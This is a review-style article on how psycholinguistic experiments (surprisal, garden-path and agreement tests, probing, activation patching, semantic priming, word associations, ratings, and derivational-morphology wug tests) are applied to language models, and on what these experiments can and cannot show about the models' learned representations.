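# Psycholinguistic experiments on language models: what surprisal, garden-path and priming tests show about learned representations

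## How an experiment on readers becomes a test of a model

Psycholinguists study how people understand and produce language, much of which they cannot observe directly. A reader halfway through a sentence has already grouped the words in some way but cannot say how, and interrupting to ask would change the task. So psycholinguists measure something observable, most often the time a reader spends on each word, and choose sentences so that a difference in that time has few possible causes.

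"The horse raced past the barn fell", from a 1970 paper by Bever, is the standard example of a garden-path sentence, whose opening favours an analysis that a later word rules out. English speakers tend to take "raced" as the main verb and then have trouble fitting "fell" into the sentence. But the sentence is grammatical and means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. Adding "that was" before "raced" removes most of the trouble at "fell". The word "fell" is the same in both versions, so its length, frequency and meaning cannot explain the difference, which leaves the reader's analysis of the earlier words. The extra time readers spend on "fell" in the original version is evidence that they commit to a structure, at least provisionally, before the sentence is over.

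Researchers now run experiments of this kind on language models, which are neural networks trained to assign probabilities to the next word, or to a hidden word, given its context. These models write fluent English, but Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that this fluency could come from knowledge of grammatical structure or from a very large stock of shallow statistical patterns. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by testing a model on carefully matched sentences. They can also record the model's internal states word by word, change them, and run the sentence again, which they cannot do with a human reader.

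### What takes the reader's place

To run the experiment on a language model, researchers replace the participant with the model and keep the sentences mostly unchanged. The response they measure is the probability the model assigns to the critical word, which is the word where the compared sentences should differ in difficulty.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers that each recompute it. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training repeatedly compares those probabilities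 with the token that came next in real text and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

Architectures differ in how they carry information from earlier words to the current one. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward, so whatever it retains of the sentence has to fit in that state. Most of the early experiments used a recurrent design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep the states of all the earlier tokens. For each token, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compute weights over the others and combine their vectors according to those weights. A verb's state can therefore draw directly on its subject's state, however far back the subject is.

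A more important difference for the choice of experiment is which words a model uses as context. Recurrent language models and most transformers, including the GPT series, work from left to right, so the probability of a word depends only on the words before it. Masked models such as Google's BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. They can still be tested on whether "is" or "are" belongs in a blank, but access to later words spoils a garden-path experiment, which depends on the reader not yet having seen the word that resolves the ambiguity. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) tested only left-to-right models for this reason.

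### Surprisal

Experimenters rarely work with the raw probability. They take its negative logarithm, the word's surprisal:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that is certain has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and a word with probability 1/64 has 6. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Because probabilities multiply along a sentence, surprisals add, so the surprisal of a phrase, or of a word that the model splits into several tokens, is the sum over its parts.

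Surprisal is also the quantity that training reduces, since a word's surprisal is exactly its contribution to the model's training error, as Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues note in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019). Reading time is not so directly connected to what a reader has learned, because it also depends on tiredness, eyesight and impatience.

Why should the surprisal of a word reveal anything about structure? Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, give the argument for a pair of openings, "The old man the…" and "The old manned the…". The next word, "the", makes sense only if the word before it was a verb. Call that structural fact X and the context C. Then

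P(the | C) = P(the | X, C) · P(X | C) + P(the | not X, C) · P(not X | C)

The second product is close to zero because "the" hardly ever follows "the old man" when "man" is a noun. The surprisal is then the negative logarithm of the remaining product, which equals the surprisal of "the" given that "man" is a verb plus the surprisal of "man" being a verb.

Suppose that "the" has probability 1/4 after a verb in either sentence. "Manned" can only be a verb, so the probability of the verb analysis, P(X | C), is 1 and "the" has a surprisal of 2 bits. "Man" is usually a noun. If P(X | C) is 1/16, "the" has probability 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits. The 4-bit difference is the surprisal of the verb analysis.

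The argument holds only if "the" is about equally likely after the verb in both sentences and nearly impossible otherwise, and only if P(X | C) refers to something. A network outputs probabilities for words, not structures, so the 4 bits measure a structural expectation only if some part of the computation corresponds to X. Whether any part does is in dispute, and behaviour alone will not settle it.

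### Minimal pairs and factorial designs

The simplest controlled comparison is the minimal pair, two sentences identical except for the property being tested. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" forms a minimal pair with the ungrammatical version that has "is" in place of "are". A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" the higher probability, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen and colleagues applied this test to neural networks in 2016.

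One pair of sentences proves little, because a model that favoured "are" everywhere would pass. Researchers usually add a pair with the singular and plural nouns swapped, "The key to the cabinets is" and "The key to the cabinets are", and repeat the comparison over a few dozen sets of sentences with different words. Each set is called an item, and the versions within it are called conditions. Comparing conditions within items removes most of the variation due to vocabulary.

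Testing some properties requires two manipulations at once. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", where "kicked" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "found". The garden path should disappear if "kicked" is replaced with "forgotten", which cannot be a past tense, or if "who was" is added before the verb. Crossing the two changes gives a two-by-two design. The surprisals at "found" below are invented to show the arithmetic.

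| | "kicked" | "forgotten" |
|---|---|---|
| The child … in the chaos found | 12 bits | 8 bits |
| The child who was … in the chaos found | 7 bits | 6 bits |

In the top row, the surprisal of "found" is 4 bits higher after "kicked" than after "forgotten". Part of that difference may come from meaning rather than structure, since finding one's way home is perhaps likelier after being forgotten than after being kicked. The bottom row estimates that part, because "who was" removes the ambiguity there and the verbs still differ by 1 bit. Subtracting leaves an interaction, in the statistical sense, of 3 bits, which is due to the combination of an ambiguous verb and a missing "who was". Hu and colleagues count an item as passed only if "found" is less surprising in each of the two repaired versions than in the ambiguous one and the interaction has the right sign. Across their 34 sets of tests,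 guessing meets such criteria about a quarter of the time. They built most of the tests so that a model that only counts five-word sequences cannot beat chance.

The same logic applies to sentences with no ambiguity. In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) wrote 23 items like "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office". After the "as" clause, a main clause has to follow. The word "as" should therefore make the second clause less surprising, and a full stop after "textbook" more surprising, than in the same sentences without "as". This interaction was significant for both of the large English LSTMs they tested.

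The 2019 study measured the two halves of the interaction separately and added two small models. All four models treated the second clause as more probable after "as". Only two treated a full stop before that clause as less probable: an LSTM trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and a network that builds an explicit parse tree as it predicts, trained on only about a million tokens. An LSTM trained on the same million tokens showed no such effect, and neither did the largest model, trained on about 800 million. Futrell and colleagues suggest that a model needs either a lot of data or built-in syntax to learn the full requirement, but the largest model's failure means that the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. That model's interaction came from only one half of the effect, so an interaction alone can mislead. When Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2, a transformer from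 2019, it showed the expected effect on 95.7% of items for the full stop and 100% for the second clause.

### From theories of reading to networks as subjects

Each of these experiments depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a measurement to an unobserved process or representation. The linking hypothesis for surprisal began as a theory about people.

Neural networks had entered psycholinguistics before that theory did. In studies published in 1990 and 1991, Elman trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word. In the later study, he used sentences with nested relative clauses and found that the networks' internal states carried information about the nesting. But researchers did not yet have a standard way to turn a prediction into an expected reading time.

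Hale (2001), *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that a word is harder to read the higher its surprisal. The model was a probabilistic grammar rather than a neural network, with a parser that keeps every analysis compatible with the words so far. Each new word rules out some analyses, and its surprisal grows with the share of probability they held. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", a toy grammar gave each word up to "barn" a surprisal of at most 1 bit, and "fell" about 5.9 bits. "Fell" rules out the main-verb analysis, which held most of the probability, so the model predicts the difficulty without a special mechanism for reanalysis.

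Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula by another road. Let a comprehender hold a probability distribution over all complete structures that the sentence might turn out to have, and let the difficulty of a word be the size of the change it forces in that distribution. The standard measure of such a change is relative entropy:

D = Σ P_new(T) · log [P_new(T) / P_old(T)], summed over structures T

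When word w arrives, the probability of every structure incompatible with it drops to zero. The surviving structures keep their relative proportions, so their probabilities all rise by the same factor, 1/P(w | context). The logarithm is therefore the same for every T in the sum, and since the new probabilities add up to 1, D equals −log P(w | context), which is the surprisal of w.

The result implies that structure affects reading difficulty only through word probabilities, which Levy calls a causal bottleneck. Any two systems that assign the same word probabilities therefore predict the same difficulty, even if their representations differ. This lets researchers test the theory of reading without deciding which grammar is right, but it is also the central problem for anyone who wants to infer representations from surprisal.

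In 2018, Futrell and colleagues proposed treating a neural network as the subject of a psycholinguistic experiment, with surprisal as the analogue of reading time, and they expanded the proposal the following year. They said they were not trying to model human difficulty. The hypothesis that links surprisal to human reading times is therefore separate from the one that links it to a model's predictions. Surprisal may predict reading times badly, which is a question for experiments on readers, and still measure the model's predictions exactly.

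Surprisal is one of several ways to link a model to human behaviour. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss it alongside measuring the similarity of internal vectors and asking a model for its judgement in words. They warn that a strong match with people on one of these measures can weaken or vanish on another. Any claim that a model behaves like a person therefore depends on how the model was measured.

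### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Millière sorts the evidence about what models know of syntax into behavioural, probing and interventional studies. The three support claims of different strength.

A behavioural result, such as a surprisal difference across well-matched conditions, shows that the model's predictions depend on the property under test or on something that varied with it in the materials. It does not identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Lee and Schuster tested GPT-2 on reflexive pronouns such as "himself" in sentences where the verb determines the correct antecedent. The model performed at ceiling when no other noun stood between the pronoun and its antecedent. When there was a noun in between and the antecedent was the subject, the model fell to chance and tended to match the nearer noun. In the sentences without an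 intervening noun, following the grammar and choosing the nearest noun give the same answer. Better test sentences can rule out such shortcuts, but only those that researchers have thought of.

Decoding examines a model's internal states. The experimenter runs many sentences through the model, stores the hidden states at some layer, labels each with a property (say, whether the subject is singular or plural), and trains a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to recover the label from the state vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the state contains the information. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015, when researchers first trained such classifiers on fixed word vectors. Much of the later work has studied BERT, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based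 Language Models* (2024). *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes often recover more than a model's next-word predictions reveal, including syntactic trees.

A model may not use all the information in its states. A state can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as leftovers from earlier processing, which no later step uses. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing particular properties from a model's states and measuring how much its predictions worsened. They found that how well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

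A probe may also learn the task from its labelled examples, and so succeed even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang train a second probe on scrambled labels, which it can only memorise, and report the gap between the two accuracies. If the second probe is nearly as accurate as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model. This control addresses probes that are too powerful, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

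Testing whether a hidden state influences a model's behaviour requires changing that state. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one input, stores a hidden state, and substitutes it for the corresponding state while the model processes another input. For example, the experimenter can copy the state at "key" in "The key near the cabinet" over the state at "keys" in "The keys near the cabinet". If the model's preference then switches from "are" to "is", that state influences the choice of verb. The usual measure is the difference between the logits of the two verbs, which equals the difference between their surprisals in nats, so the patching and behavioural experiments measure the same response.

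A hidden state encodes much besides grammatical number, so finer methods swap only part of it. Distributed alignment search, for instance, learns which directions in the vector space to swap so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Whether all or part of the state is swapped, a successful intervention shows that changing the state causes the prediction to change. Concluding that the model normally works this way also requires assuming that it could have reached the altered state without intervention.

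Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this assumption often fails. In their simplest example, the natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r. An intervention combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the far right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top. The new state lies at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, though each coordinate is within the natural range. They found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce states that depart from the natural distribution. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved. Others can activate pathways that ordinary text never activates, and these pathways may even produce the expected answer.

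Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed through pathways that a model doesn't normally use. They planted such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed silent on every test sentence and fired only when an intervention pushed the model beyond its normal range, so switching them off showed which successes depended on them. Distributed alignment search optimises for the right answer, so it can learn to use these pathways if they are present during training. When it was trained this way on a task of choosing "he" or "she", and the pathways were visible as unusual activity in single units, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100% of its successes.

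The problem was milder in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity in single units. The figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but it came from a deliberate stress test in which the search had to avoid the directions known to carry the real signal. The low figures are evidence against false successes that depend on out-of-range units, but not against those that depend on unusual combinations of units within their usual ranges, which the check tends to miss.

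None of the three methods replaces the others, and the order in which researchers use them matters. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) follows the usual sequence, using a behavioural test to confirm that each model handles the construction before searching for the mechanism.

Millière connects these methods to a philosophical account of representation. On this account, a pattern of activity represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system uses that information in the task, and if the pattern can be wrong. A probe gives evidence that the information is present, and a drop in performance when the information is erased gives evidence that the model uses it. Evidence that the pattern can be wrong comes from correcting the model's errors. When a model has chosen the wrong verb, nudging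 its state towards the correct grammatical number can correct the choice, as one would expect if the state had misrepresented the subject. By this standard, even a clean surprisal difference is only a reason to look for a representation.

### Why the models are small and open

Most of these experiments use models that anyone can download, often with a few billion parameters or fewer, such as GPT-2, BERT, the Pythia series, and the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Behavioural tests need the exact probability of a word the experimenter chooses, often an unlikely one. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. Sampling is a poor substitute because a word with a surprisal of 20 bits appears about once in a million samples. Probes and patching also need the hidden states, and Shah and colleagues note that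 closed commercial models may not provide them.

Another advantage of small models is that researchers can train them from scratch. Hu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on samples of 1 to 42 million tokens of the same newswire text, so they could attribute differences in the results to architecture or to quantity of data. Researchers outside the companies can't do this with commercial systems. Quantity also matters when comparing models with people. Wilcox and colleagues estimated that GPT-2's training text, some 8 billion tokens, amounts to about eight human lifetimes of language.

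The drawback is that it is unclear how widely the findings apply. The much larger systems that most people now use may perform the same task through a different mechanism from the one found in GPT-2. Even among open models, results from one do not always hold for another. Liu and Chen, for example, found a contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and the GPT-2 and Pythia models.

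## Single words: semantic priming and human ratings

People recognise "nurse" as a word slightly faster after reading "doctor" than after reading an unrelated word such as "guitar". Psychologists call this effect semantic priming. The first word is the prime and the second is the target. Meyer and Schvaneveldt first demonstrated the effect in 1971 with a lexical decision task, in which participants judge whether a string of letters is a real word. Because the task does not direct attention to how the two words are related, researchers generally assume that the effect is automatic, according to *Establishing semantic relatedness through ratings, reaction times, and semantic vectors*.

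Collins and Loftus proposed the best-known explanation of semantic priming in 1975. In their model, concepts are nodes in a network, and reading "doctor" activates its node. Some of the activation spreads to neighbouring nodes such as "nurse", so "nurse" needs less additional activation before the reader recognises it. On this view, the size of the priming effect indicates how close two concepts are in memory.

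The semantic priming effect is small but reliable across large groups. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* found it in data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. In one experiment in *Revisiting novel word semantic priming*, participants took about 526 milliseconds to respond after a related prime and 533 after an unrelated one.

Researchers disagree about which relation between words matters for priming, and the same question arises for language models. "Doctor" and "nurse" have similar meanings, but they also often appear together. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) point out in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* that both kinds of relation produce priming in people, and that pairs such as "cow" and "sheep", which are similar in meaning but seldom occur together, do too.

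### From reaction times to BERT

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, transferred the experiment to BERT, which fills in hidden words. They put a prime in front of a sentence, hid the target in that sentence, and measured what they called facilitation:

F = S(target | unrelated prime, sentence) − S(target | related prime, sentence)

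S is surprisal in bits, so F is positive when the target is more probable after the related prime than after the unrelated one. Because both versions contain a prime, F excludes any effect of merely adding a word.

The word pairs came from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of response times from 768 people. Misra and colleagues used 2,112 sets, each with a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime. They combined each set with ten short-story sentences, chosen to differ in how strongly they narrow down the missing word. They measured this constraint as the highest probability that BERT gave to any word in the blank without a prime, averaged over two sizes of the model. An eleventh sentence, "the last word of this sentence is ___", gave almost no information about the target.

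In an example with invented probabilities, the target is "pilot" in "I want to become a ___", and the primes are "airplane" and "table". If "pilot" has probability 1/128 after "table" and 1/16 after "airplane", its surprisals are 7 and 4 bits, so F is 3 bits. In a more constraining sentence, such as "The plane landed safely thanks to its ___", "pilot" might have probability 1/2 even after "table". Its surprisal would then be 1 bit, so F could not exceed 1 bit even if "airplane" made "pilot" certain.

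Misra and colleagues found that facilitation shrank as constraint rose, in both sizes of BERT and for all ten types of word relation they compared. They concluded that BERT relies on a single related word mainly when the sentence offers little other information. But part of the decline may come from the measure. In the invented example, "airplane" multiplies the odds of "pilot" by about 8.5. Multiplying the odds by the same amount in the second sentence would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.89, which gives an F of only 0.84 bits. So a smaller F does not by itself show that the prime had less influence on the model.

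But this cannot explain why F was often negative in constraining sentences. One sentence described a young artist who "spent many hours a day ___". The larger BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated prime "champagne" but only 0.10 after "drawing", so F was about −3 bits. After "drawing", it gave "drawing" itself a probability of 0.88. Kassner and Schütze had reported similar errors with misleading primes before factual statements. Repetition does not explain every case. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", "bacon" had a probability of 0.78 after "meteorite", but after "pork" neither "bacon" nor "pork" was among the five most likely words.

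Misra and colleagues see a possible parallel with people. A 1988 study by Schwanenflugel and LaCount found that constraining sentences also limit priming in human readers, speeding up responses only to the most expected completions. These similar results could still have different causes.

### Larger models

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) stayed closer to the human task by asking GPT-3 whether the target was a word. GPT-3 was more confident that it was after a related prime than after an unrelated one. The analysis left out targets that GPT-3 recognised with over 99% confidence after both primes, so the result applies only to words for which its confidence had room to rise.

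A more recent replication shows how difficult the experiment is on a closed model. Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, gave GPT-4o mini 250 sentences with a missing word, each once with a related prime and once with an unrelated one. In "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes", for instance, the target was "above" and the primes were "below" and "postage". They could retrieve probabilities only for the model's answer and the 15 most likely alternatives, so about 40% of the target probabilities were missing. Priming was significant in the 127 pairs that had both probabilities. When they filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

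They conclude that priming is more fragile in the model than in people, but the missing data are a likelier explanation. Targets were probably missing mainly because they were improbable, so estimates based on the observed values would tend to be too high. Dropping incomplete pairs creates a different bias, because it keeps the sentences in which the target was fairly likely after either prime, where Misra and colleagues would predict the least priming. An open model would avoid both problems.

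Earlier related words affect a word's surprisal even when the context makes that word unlikely. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that separates association from expectation. "Before long, he opened the menu" is natural after "John entered the restaurant" and odd after "John left the restaurant", though "restaurant" is equally related to "menu" in both. After "John entered the apartment", "menu" is both unexpected and unrelated. Across three German experiments, simple association distorted the models' surprisal, especially in smaller models. This kind of priming is therefore partly a failure to follow the situation the text describes.

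### Learned co-occurrence or a store of meanings?

The main objection to these experiments is that facilitation may show only that the model has learned which words occur together, which does not require a lasting store of meanings organised like human memory. The prime is part of the text that the model is continuing. Texts that mention airplanes often mention pilots, and training rewards a model for using that fact. Misra and colleagues found the largest facilitation for synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, but acknowledge that such pairs may co-occur more often in BERT's training text.

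Priming experiments that would show a change in memory in people do not show one in models, because the prime stays in the model's input. After reading "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", people more often give a job-related word such as "work" when asked for a word associated with "post". *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that two chatbots, ChatGPT and Vicuna, did so too. The sentence must have left some trace in people's memory, but a chatbot can still use the sentence itself, and its parameters do not change during the conversation.

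Digutsch and Kosinski avoided the problem by removing the context. They objected that even punctuation around a prime changes the result. In GPT-3, for example, the log-probability of "race" rose from −10.27 in "car race" to −6.52 in "car-race". They took the vector for each word on its own from a GPT-3 model designed to measure similarity, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. "Lime" and "lemon" scored 0.35, while "tourist" and "lemon" scored −0.03.

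Across 6,646 word pairs, GPT-3's similarity ranking matched the human ranking, with the closest associates first and unrelated words last. The type of relation mattered much more for GPT-3 than for people. On average, antonyms reached the 68th percentile of similarity and synonyms the 62nd, but phrasal pairs such as "mountain" and "top" reached only about the 30th. Digutsch and Kosinski conclude that GPT-3's semantic network is organised around meaning rather than co-occurrence.

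This reply is only partial. It shows that the associations do not depend on a prime in the text, but it used a model built to capture similarity, so we would expect that model to prefer similar words. The contrast between meaning and co-occurrence is also not clear-cut. Digutsch and Kosinski assume that antonyms seldom occur together, but one of their pairs is "pro" and "con", which often do. Co-occurrence can also produce similarity indirectly. As *A Novel Approach to Map the Causal Impact of Brain Stimulation* explains, a model can learn that "wine" resembles "beer" because both appear near "glass". The control is therefore evidence that the model does more than record neighbouring words, but its knowledge could still come entirely from how words are distributed in text.

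*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews studies in which words more similar to their context had lower surprisal, with correlations of −0.46 to −0.61 for GPT-3. It describes this as strong evidence of correlation but says that direct evidence that similarity plays a causal role in the predictions is still lacking.

### Word associations and hidden states

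Psychologists also study semantic memory by giving people a cue word and asking for the first words that come to mind. The answers to many cues form a set of association norms. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) produced equivalent norms with three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. They took about 12,000 cues from an existing human study and asked each model 100 times per cue for three associates. When they linked cues to responses in a network and simulated spreading activation, the results correlated with human response times in lexical decision.

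However, a hundred answers from one model were less varied than answers from a hundred people. The human data contained about 117,000 different responses, Llama 3's about 105,000, Mistral's 41,000 and Haiku's 15,000.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers reveal how the model itself represents words. They gave 5,000 common nouns as cues to eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In free association, the model gave five words for each cue. In forced choice, it picked the two words most related to the cue from a list of 16, with 313 lists per cue to cover every other noun. The researchers measured how similar the nouns were to each other, first by the responses they led to and then by the direction of their hidden states, and correlated the two sets of similarities.

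| Source of the word similarities | Mean correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

A model's free associations predicted its hidden states less well than other models' hidden states did, and no better than vectors from an unrelated system. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since different cues rarely share responses when any word is allowed. Forced choices were better predictors, but most of what they revealed was common to all the models. Adding both kinds of behaviour to the other predictors raised the share of variance explained in new words only from 56.9% to 58.7%. The study is correlational, and Schiekiera and colleagues say that altering the hidden states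 and repeating the tasks would be a stronger test.

### Ratings of sound, emotion and memorability

Psychologists have also collected human ratings of single words, including how pleasant a word's meaning is (its valence) and whether an invented word suits a round or a spiky shape. Most people match "bouba" with a round shape and "kiki" with a spiky one, an example of sound symbolism.

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, looked for both properties in Llama-3.3-70B. They told the model it was a native speaker of English, Dutch or Chinese, or bilingual in English and one of the others. They then asked it to classify 648 invented words by shape and 1,034 real words by valence, and trained probes on the hidden states at every tenth layer. Under the English identity, the model classified 70.5% of the invented words correctly. The probe's accuracy was 59% at the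 first layer and 99% at the tenth.

The gap between 70.5% and 99% could mean that the model has information it fails to use in its answers, or that the probe learned the rule from its training examples. An invented word's label depends on its sounds, which its spelling reflects, so a probe that recovers some of the letters can learn which ones go with "round". Scrambling the labels, the usual control for an overly powerful probe, would not detect this, because the letters also predict the labels of new words. Training the same probe on the spelling alone would be a better comparison.

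The valence results seem to show that the assigned language changes the model's representations:

| Assigned native language | Words shown | Correct answers | Probe accuracy in deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99% | over 99% |
| Chinese | Dutch | 87% | about 90% |
| Dutch | Chinese in Roman letters | 56% | at most 74% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a Chinese identity produces stronger representations of valence than a Dutch one. However, to imitate people judging a foreign language, they gave the Chinese identity Dutch words and the Dutch identity Chinese words spelled without characters or tones. The difference may arise because Llama has learned Dutch words better than Chinese words in this spelling. Separating the two explanations would require giving both identities the same words.

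Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to estimate the memorability of words and sentences. Memorability is how accurately participants tell whether they have already seen a word or sentence in an experiment. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 and "We want to make it better" 0.56. The models' estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the human data, even when the prompt included three examples. People's own estimates for sentences correlate only weakly with the measured scores, at 0.24.

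The results changed after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. After training on 527 words and their scores, the models' estimates explained 53 to 59% of the variance in the scores of words they had not been trained on. A regression on word frequency and the numbers of meanings and synonyms explained 28%. For sentences, the fine-tuned models explained 45 to 49% of the variance, and a similar regression explained 32%.

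Without fine-tuning, the models' estimates explained about 27% of the variance in reading times from eye-tracking, but only 2 to 5% in those from self-paced reading, where participants press a key to see each word. Fine-tuning raised the self-paced figure to 15 to 21%. On the eye-tracking data, it improved GPT-4o mini's estimates but worsened Gemma's and Qwen's.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the models' representations already contained the relevant information and that fine-tuning made it available. This is plausible, since a few hundred examples are too few to learn much about English from scratch. But fine-tuning changes the model, and the human scores supply the link between that information and memorability. Successful fine-tuning therefore shows that the model encodes properties of words that predict how well people remember them, such as how distinctive their meanings are, but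 not that the original model represented memorability itself.

Probes for ratings have the same limitation. A probe that predicts the valence of new words may rely on their topic or on the words that tend to appear near them in text. To show that the model uses valence itself, an intervention would have to change the model's pleasantness ratings for a word without changing the other information it encodes about that word.

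## New words and familiar phrases

A language model that writes "dogs" for more than one dog may have learned how English forms plurals, or it may only have stored "dogs", which appeared many times in its training data. Linguists have the same disagreement about people. On one view, speakers extract general patterns and apply them to new words. Exemplar theories hold that speakers store the words and phrases they encounter and treat a new one like the stored ones it most resembles. Many current accounts combine the two. Psycholinguists use invented words to test for general patterns and familiar phrases to test for storage.

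The first kind of test goes back to Berko, who in 1958 showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then showed them two and asked them to complete "There are two ___". The children who said "wugs" had never heard the word, so they cannot have memorised it. But the test doesn't show whether they applied a rule that adds "-s" to any noun or formed the plural by analogy with stored words such as "bugs" and "rugs".

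Language models have a mixed record on wug tests. *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark for Modern Greek, notes that models asked to inflect an invented word sometimes return a form of a common real word instead. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), five transformer designs learned an irregular pattern in real Spanish verbs, but none treated invented verbs as people do. Across languages, the size of the speaker community predicts model accuracy better than grammatical complexity does (*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*), presumably because larger communities write more of the training text.

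### Choosing between "-ity" and "-ness"

Rules and analogy both predict "wugs", so telling them apart requires a pattern that varies more. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used nouns formed from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" mostly take "-ness" (selfishness), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training text, the Pile, is public. They confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occur in the Pile, then used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns for each adjective.

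They also fitted two cognitive models to the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The rule model derives many rules and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy model stores every example and picks the ending with the most support among similar adjectives. Each model had two versions, one counting every distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence, so common words weigh more.

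The predictions diverge for the noun formed from the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "-ity" because it applies a rule that adjectives in "-tive" take that ending. Of the nouns formed from real adjectives in "-lative", 88 end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", so the analogy model also predicts "-ity" if it counts distinct words. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the analogy model predicts "-ness", as GPT-J did, if it counts occurrences.

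For "-able" and "-ish", all the cognitive models matched GPT-J's choices equally well. They differed on the variable endings:

| Share of GPT-J's choices matched | "-ive" | "-ous" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, counting distinct words | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Rules, counting occurrences | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| Analogy, counting distinct words | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| Analogy, counting occurrences | 68.8% | 70.3% |

The analogy model based on occurrences matched best, although for "-ive" its lead over the corresponding rule model was not significant. It still got about three choices in ten wrong, compared with about five in ten for guessing.

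Hofmann and colleagues also tested real words. They argue that if GPT-J built "selfishness" by rule each time, the word's frequency in training should not matter. But GPT-J preferred the existing noun to the non-existent alternative more strongly when that noun occurred over 100 times in the Pile than when it occurred at most ten times. This held for every ending and every prompt, and they conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule. The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular forms, but weaker evidence that it lacks a general pattern as well, because training raises the probability of any frequent word, even one the model could have built.

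People seem to generalise differently from the language models. Analogy over distinct words best predicted the majority choices of 22 English speakers, matching 76% of them for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise over the words they know, while the language models' choices are influenced by how often each word occurs. The comparison with GPT-4 is less direct because they had to prompt it to state a preference.

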